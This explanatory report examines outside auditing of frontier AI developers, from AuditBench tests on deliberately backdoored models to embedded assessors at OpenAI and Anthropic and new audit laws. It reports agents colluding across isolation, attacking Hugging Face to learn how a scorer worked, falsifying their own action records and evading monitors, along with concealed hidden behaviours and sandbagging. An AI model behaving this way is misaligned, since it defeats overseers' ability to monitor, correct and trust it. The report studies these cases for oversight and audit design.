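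*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. The researchers trained 56 Llama models, each with 70 billion weights, to have hidden behaviours. There were 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of teaching the model not to admit it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

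| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second AI model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
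| Altering the internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods are all black-box, and the worst needs white-box access. Trying to make the model's answers more honest often produced confessions to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. So extra access can lead an auditor to find less, even though it doesn't limit what they could find.

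The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The easiest group to audit had learned its behaviours from documents describing them, as Anthropic's model had in the test with four teams. White-box tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. In the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group future frontier models will resemble most.

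Some tools helped find particular faults. Using ordinary chat, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 investigations. It found the bias 8 times with sparse autoencoders, and 15 times with prefilling and a second model writing the prompts. But another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped the agent find that. An auditor therefore needs several tools, and enough time to notice when one of them is misleading.

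These results are weaker evidence against white-box access than they seem. Haiku is a small model, and it often used its tools badly. In two thirds of the investigations where it could have continued plain text without help, it never did. A skilled person might learn much more from the weights. The researchers also didn't give the agent any training data, so nobody has repeated the part of Anthropic's test that may have mattered most. Ten guesses is also generous, because a real auditor who reported ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, wouldn't be very useful.

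The black-box access here is also broader than what most customers get. Cywiński and colleagues describe letting an auditor continue a half-written user message as non-standard, and many commercial APIs accept only complete messages in a fixed format. A closed developer could offer auditors this freedom without showing them any weights. Doing so would take very little effort, and on this evidence it might help more than some kinds of white-box access. With open weights, auditors can format the input however they like without asking.

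### Four levels of assurance

An audit's conclusion is hard to interpret unless readers know how closely the auditors could look. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Brundage published them when he launched AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
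|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, records of compute, and staff | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
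| 3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, internal safety discussions, and any system or decision | Deception that includes tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody had foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

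Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They thought auditors could reach level 2 by mid-2026, given some investment in protecting companies' secrets. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet practical. Level 4 is for cases like a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

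Level 1 roughly matches current practice, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage and colleagues call it the "peak" of current practice, which is more accurate because many assessments fall short of it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get access for days rather than weeks. For example, AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Level 1 also requires access to the probabilities of possible next words, which Casper and colleagues would class as grey-box.

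At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. Brundage and colleagues' example of a suitable conclusion is that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a finding is useful, but it doesn't rule out sandbagging. A model like Cedar could easily pass such an audit, since Cedar fooled a team that also had its weights.

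In Level 2, auditors search for sandbagging using some access to the model's internals. The blue team's results suggest that this access won't be enough unless the auditors can also train the model. Level 2 has other advantages that the experiments didn't test. Auditors repeat some of the company's own evaluations, which would reveal whether it reported only the favourable ones, and they check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

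Each level combines several things that don't always occur together. Charnock and colleagues instead rate access to the model, information about it and time separately. This works better for open models, because their auditors have full access to the weights and as much time as they like but may know almost nothing about how the developer made the model.

### What open weights leave out

Moonshot AI's paper *Kimi K3*, for example, describes the model's design in detail, including its 2.8 trillion weights, of which the model uses 104 billion for each piece of text. But NVIDIA's page for the model lists the amount of training text, and how Moonshot collected and labelled it, as "undisclosed".

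The security company Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and found that the model was good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack, according to its report *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested the model's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the release date as 16 July 2026 and says the weights were expected by 27 July. Now that the weights are public, Moonshot can't cut off access for an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

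Open weights also let an auditor distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of its filter. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared Moonshot's own service, which has a filter, with the published weights running elsewhere without one. This is the right comparison, but the model reasoned step by step only in Moonshot's service, so either the reasoning or the filter could explain any difference in the answers.

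The weights don't show how the developer uses its models internally, or whether it has a more capable version that it hasn't released. They also don't show which version its customers are using, since a company can publish one version and run another on its servers. To find these things out, auditors need compute records, logs and staff interviews, which a developer can refuse to provide for an open model as easily as for a closed one.

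A consortium could close some of these gaps by publishing more. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent was much better at identifying the subject of the fine-tuning than agents that could only ask the model questions. Auditors can make the same comparison for any project that publishes its checkpoints, as Apertus does. If the consortium also published its training data, auditors would have everything the three winning teams had. Level 2 would still require staff interviews and records of decisions.

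### The computing an audit needs

An auditor who wants to examine Kimi K3 first has to load it:

2.8 trillion weights × 1 byte = 2,800 gigabytes

2,800 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per accelerator = 35 accelerators

The model uses only a small part of its weights for each piece of text, but different pieces use different parts, so all the weights have to be in memory. Thirty-five accelerators would have no room left for the text. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so an auditor would need at least five servers, or 40 accelerators. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, these would cost about $79,000 a month.

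Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights in a format that uses about half a byte per weight. This reduces the minimum to 18 accelerators, or a few more because the format stores some extra numbers. That is still far beyond most university research groups. K3 has 40 times as many weights as the models in AuditBench, which fit on two accelerators each.

Training a model takes much more memory than asking it questions. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each weight, because it also keeps the gradients and a record of earlier changes. Training K3 this way would take 560 accelerators, at about $37,000 a day. Auditors can avoid most of this by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues did to create their hidden behaviours. Training only the additional weights might be enough to check for sandbagging, but it is less certain to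 bring out everything a well-funded attacker could.

White-box tools also require extra work, because someone has to train sparse autoencoders separately for each model. Cywiński and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both used models for which other people had already trained them. A consortium could train a set for its own model and publish them with the weights, so that each auditor wouldn't have to train their own.

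Forty H100s for three months would cost about $240,000, not much less than the lowest estimate for an entire level 1 audit. A consortium with a large machine could easily lend that much compute, since a hundred such loans would use about 4% of the GPU-hours that Jupiter could supply in a year. Lending compute to auditors is therefore one of the cheapest useful things a consortium could do, and the consortium wouldn't have to train a frontier model first.

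Auditors now get much of this help from the companies they examine. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) notes that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with. A consortium could offer auditors of open models another source.

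## What outside assessors have been allowed to see inside AI companies

In the summer of 2026, METR used about $400,000 of such credits at OpenAI, which is about the cost of a whole level 1 audit. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, were investigating the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August.

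### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). It also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

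OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved in the way the instructions require, and agents stuck with one of these looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the right answers, but they believed that a scoring program would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

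This corrected OpenAI's first account. According to The Decoder, the company had reported in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions. The difference matters for preventing another attack, because locking up the answers wouldn't stop agents that already have them. The investigators also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which matters to auditors who rely on a company's logs. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages, which appeared to be experiments.

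*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, says METR revealed the scale of the incident. But the company had the transcripts before METR did, and its own investigation was still under way. OpenAI also published a separate report that drew partly on the outsiders' work. Nobody outside the company can tell how much it would eventually have found, or disclosed, on its own.

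Three people could not have read all the material. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than thirty years of full-time work for all of them. The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked what they could. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and sometimes sided with the agents they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't rule out deliberate deception, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Using another company's model would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to send its secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided both problems, if a good enough one existed.

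It mattered a great deal that the investigators could come back for more data. At first they had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They asked how OpenAI had built this sample and noted in their drafts that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, found by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To test the new set, they chose 100 messages at random and checked whether it included the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Without the return visits, they would have had to describe the whole incident from the agents that OpenAI's first search had caught.

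The agreed questions were narrower than METR wanted. On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. Its central questions, according to The Decoder, were what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreement listed seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI. It left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack was part of a pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for improving them were also out of scope.

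OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded a later intrusion by agents into its own infrastructure. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This unproven allegation concerns the wider pattern that the investigators had agreed not to examine.

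OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public one. The investigators were free to say whether a removal mattered, and they reported no important removals beyond those marked in the text. They stand by their conclusions, but said they worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction. Their conclusions about the agents probably deserve more weight than the lack of criticism of OpenAI.

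### What assessors usually got

Even with these limits, the investigators saw much more than outside testers usually had. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that outsiders who tested a model before release needed approval to publish their results. It also had the final say over which of their findings appeared in its system cards, the safety documents published with its models. A year later, little had changed for ordinary tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got two versions of the model through an API, the raw chain of thought, and written answers to some questions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text METR published.

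Somewhat earlier, Anthropic had given METR (2025) unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff for a review of one of the company's risk reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly assessed the company's redactions. This check is useful because readers learn whether an outsider thought there was a good reason to remove a passage, even though they still can't see the passage itself.

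An assessor can also refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, its list of assessments. Anthropic released the model without one.

The best-documented access at Google and Meta was for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company might work against it. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. METR stated that no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. The advantage of a joint study over separate deals is that no company looks worse than a competitor just for having taken part. But Google and Meta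 did not give METR's staff desks and laptops for the study, and neither has matched what Anthropic and OpenAI promised in the autumn.

### Two pledges

In a September essay, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing it. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same, as Mowshowitz recounts on thezvi. Altman used the phrase "employee-like access" but didn't define it. What an employee can see depends on the job, and an engineer who runs training jobs has very different access from a lawyer at the same company.

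At first both companies wanted significant control over what assessors could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (their internal design).

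Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

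So far METR is the only assessor with these terms. Anthropic is creating two lower tiers of access. SecureBio, which also tested gpt-oss for OpenAI, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Assessors in the middle tier will get more information and won't need approval to publish. Anthropic is also arranging evaluations with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held talks with Hugging Face.

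Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that this comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners and have been examined for decades. Six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. The Hugging Face investigation supports his concern, since three people studying a single incident could read only a tiny part of the record themselves.

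METR has since reviewed two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report. It published the first review, which covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, on 20 October, and the second, which covered the risks of automating AI research, on 5 November, according to its list of publications. METR had written similar reviews before it had desks at Anthropic, so it's unclear from these two how much the new access adds.

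### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors, it dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had worked with outsiders. The company suspected them of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. Security officers examined their phones and saw that some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear.

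OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also mentions a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter, but doesn't explain what it was. The company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

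The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes this was the real reason. Balesni denies leaking OpenAI's intellectual property. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

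Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most of the outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. The published evidence doesn't settle whether their account is true. A person hiding a leak would use disappearing messages, but so do many people who are careful about security, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the three are supposed to have shared. Either way, the firings may have much the same effect on their former colleagues. If someone whose job is to talk to assessors can be fired for doing it the wrong way, the others will say as little as possible until they know what is allowed.

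Clear written rules would help with that. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, so an employee can at least check the list. But model architecture is one of those categories. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had warned inside OpenAI about new architectures that could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand and control. If Anthropic were considering such a design, METR's six employees might not be allowed to see it.

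### What METR asked for and what OpenAI agreed to

In mid-October, METR proposed that developers let assessors interview staff in private, publish promptly, and disclose what they couldn't see and what the company had redacted. Under its plan for assessing a company's unreleased models, assessors would "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to" that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools, as quoted by Mother Jones.

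OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Each assessor has its own task and terms.

Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for working covertly against the company, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

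METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will have access to checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. It sets its own priorities, but only within that run. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of the monitors but haven't settled its scope.

Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI models, has six weeks to judge the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after post-training. It can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internal activity, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks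 a lot like contract work. It also isn't an audit in Brundage and colleagues' sense, because it mainly serves OpenAI.

| | METR's requests in October | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A broad survey of misaligned behaviour | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate task for each assessor; for METR, one training run |
| Code and systems | What an employee studying similar questions would have | Roughly what the company's risk teams have, without model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records, depending on the task |
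| Staff | Private interviews | Staff encouraged to share information, with listed exceptions | For Apollo and Transluce, people OpenAI has approved |
| Redactions | Openness about what is missing | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Publication | Prompt | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports from Apollo; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |

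OpenAI comes closest to meeting METR's requests on redactions, but falls furthest short on contact with staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would discourage employees who have something awkward to report. One argument for a list is that employees on it have written proof that they're allowed to talk, which Korbak apparently lacked. But a list could provide that proof without restricting conversations that employees start themselves.

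Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test. If Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, but it can also keep out true information that nobody wrote down.

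### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Several critics said that OpenAI had walked back Altman's promise. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews are important because employees can tell assessors what they are missing.

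METR can look for misbehaviour in a training run without reading employees' Slack messages, but it would almost certainly need them to find out whether managers ignored a warning about that run. None of the four agreements includes a question of that kind. Mowshowitz considers this the main gap, because he thinks an embedded assessor's primary job is to check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

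Nathan Calvin, another critic, called METR's scope extremely narrow, though he considers the four collaborations a reasonable first step. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, and objects that OpenAI dictates different terms to each organisation. Different tasks do need different access. Goodfire, for example, has more use for a model's weights than for interviews with managers. But the differences in publication rights are harder to justify that way, and because of them, Apollo's silence about an internal model doesn't mean the same thing as Transluce's.

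OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded assessments exists yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The point about standards is fair, since embedding is only a few months old. However, OpenAI had METR's proposal to start from. METR had published it a month earlier, and Anthropic had already accepted a good part of it.

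### What the assessors found and what changed

Assessors have made their clearest discoveries when a company asked them to attack its systems. From 21 July to 11 August, while the Hugging Face investigation was under way, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on devices that stayed in the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

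OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. The company received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary in October, with redactions that the assessors weren't allowed to point out. The terms for publication were therefore worse than those for the Hugging Face report, although the access to code was better.

METR had already done a similar exercise at Anthropic. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the company's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which were published in March 2026. At both companies, one or two outsiders found flaws within three weeks that the company's own engineers apparently hadn't. This is good evidence that outsiders add something, but because the exercises were designed to find flaws, they don't show that outsiders would be equally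 good at finding misconduct.

Outside assessors can make some such discoveries without working inside the company. In July 2025, the US government's CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that an attacker could have used to take over the agent's session. CAISI's team first thought the product's defences made these vulnerabilities useless, but then combined them with a trick on the model itself and succeeded about half the time. The team had early access to the product, which helped it understand the design, and ran its later tests on the released version.

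There is less evidence that assessors have exposed something a company was hiding. The Hugging Face report changed the public account of why the agents attacked and how many took part. But OpenAI supplied the data voluntarily and was itself still learning about the incident, so the earlier account seems more likely to have been incomplete than to have hidden something. The question of concealment was also mostly outside the agreed scope.

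A company can't show an assessor an incident it has missed. In September, Anthropic described four tests in which its models had reached the open internet without permission. It had to scan about 481 million transcripts to find them, and it didn't discover a January incident until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. METR worked on two reviews at Anthropic in the meantime, but it was looking at other things. An embedded team would need permission and enough computing power to run searches on that scale before anyone could expect it to catch such a case.

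Most of the decisions that assessors have demonstrably influenced are small. OpenAI fixed flaws, shared a wider set of transcripts and used the investigators' findings in its own report. None of these accounts describes an assessor delaying a release or stopping a training run, and Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 evidently did neither. Assessors could have had such influence without the public knowing, since companies rarely explain why they postponed something. An agreement between OpenAI and Transluce may produce better evidence. They intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how the results of OpenAI's alignment tests affect its decisions about releasing models.

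## Who appoints, pays and protects the auditor

In nearly all these arrangements, the company chose its auditors and could decide not to invite them again. The best evidence on whether this distorts what auditors report comes from a two-year field experiment in the western Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own.

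### An experiment with 473 factories

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 of them moved to a new system, and the rest kept the old one. The researchers chose at random which plants would move. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
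2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

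The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. Random assignment may have caused most of the improvement, or auditors may have become honest mainly because someone might repeat their measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the system might not get the same result.

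### What carries over to AI companies

AI assessors probably don't invent results the way some of Gujarat's auditors did, because there are few of them, many work for non-profits, and they would have little to offer without a reputation for honesty. They face subtler pressure, and the investigators at OpenAI admitted that even unpaid assessors can feel it if they hope to be invited back.

Random assignment would reduce an auditor's incentive to be lenient, because a company couldn't reward leniency with another contract. But it works best when there are many auditors. If four qualified auditors shared five AI companies, a random draw would send the same one back to a company a quarter of the time, and every company would soon know all four. Auditors also have different skills. SecureBio can test a model's knowledge of biology, but it couldn't simply take over METR's work on misaligned agents.

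An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a pollution test. A technician can measure a chimney's smoke again in a day and compare the reading with a legal limit. Repeating what Brundage and colleagues call a level 2 audit would take months and cost another $1 million or more. There are few agreed limits for AI, so two honest teams could disagree.

A cheaper test may be possible. Researchers already know how to train models with hidden faults, as they did for AuditBench. A regulator could give an auditor several models, one with a planted fault, and record whether the auditor found the fault and whether it wrongly reported faults in the others. This would test skill as well as honesty. It wouldn't show whether the auditor would report a manager who had ignored a warning, since a manager's conduct can't be planted in a model.

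The factories also had a reason to act on the results, because the state's regulator could punish a plant that exceeded the limits. Honest reports about AI companies would probably have less effect if nobody had the power to act on them.

### Auditing company accounts after Enron

Financial auditing is closer to AI auditing in that four firms audit most large companies. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million to check its accounts and $27 million for other work. An auditor who objected too strongly risked losing both fees. Enron, which had hidden large debts, collapsed the following year.

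Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and made the lead partner on each audit step aside after five years. It also moved the choice of auditor from a listed company's managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers.

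The record since then is mixed. The board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 40% of the audits inspected in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures make auditing look worse than it is, because the board deliberately picks many of the riskier audits, and a poor audit doesn't mean the accounts are wrong. Still, financial auditors have had two decades to get used to the rules, and they have far more detailed standards than AI auditors do.

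Inspections also fail if the auditor knows in advance what the inspectors will look at. Staff at KPMG, one of the four big firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, which let them tidy up the files. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Anyone who planted faults in AI models to test auditors would also have to keep the list of faults secret from them.

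### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York also have laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

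The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The rule covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest kinds of bribery, but an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year still has a reason to please the developer.

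The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The law doesn't name model weights or staff interviews, so the auditor and developer could easily disagree about what is necessary. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

Auditors must check whether the developer met the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework, and assess its internal controls. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. This is an improvement on self-reporting. However, the law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to promise on each, so the developer can make vague promises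 that are easy to keep.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds. The auditor may therefore be the only one outside the company who reads the full version.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped its first audit might pay less in penalties than a level 2 audit costs, though it would attract a lot of unwelcome attention. The same maximums apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, so an unfavorable audit could lead to a penalty even though the law doesn't penalize a developer for the auditor's opinion itself.

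The law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. Auditors aren't on that list, so an employee in Korbak's position would get no clear protection from this part of the law for what he told outside assessors.

### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors without requiring any company to hire one. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to show that they have the expertise to assess AI risks and can manage conflicts of interest. They may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates" but not fees that depend on the result, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB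 813* (2026).

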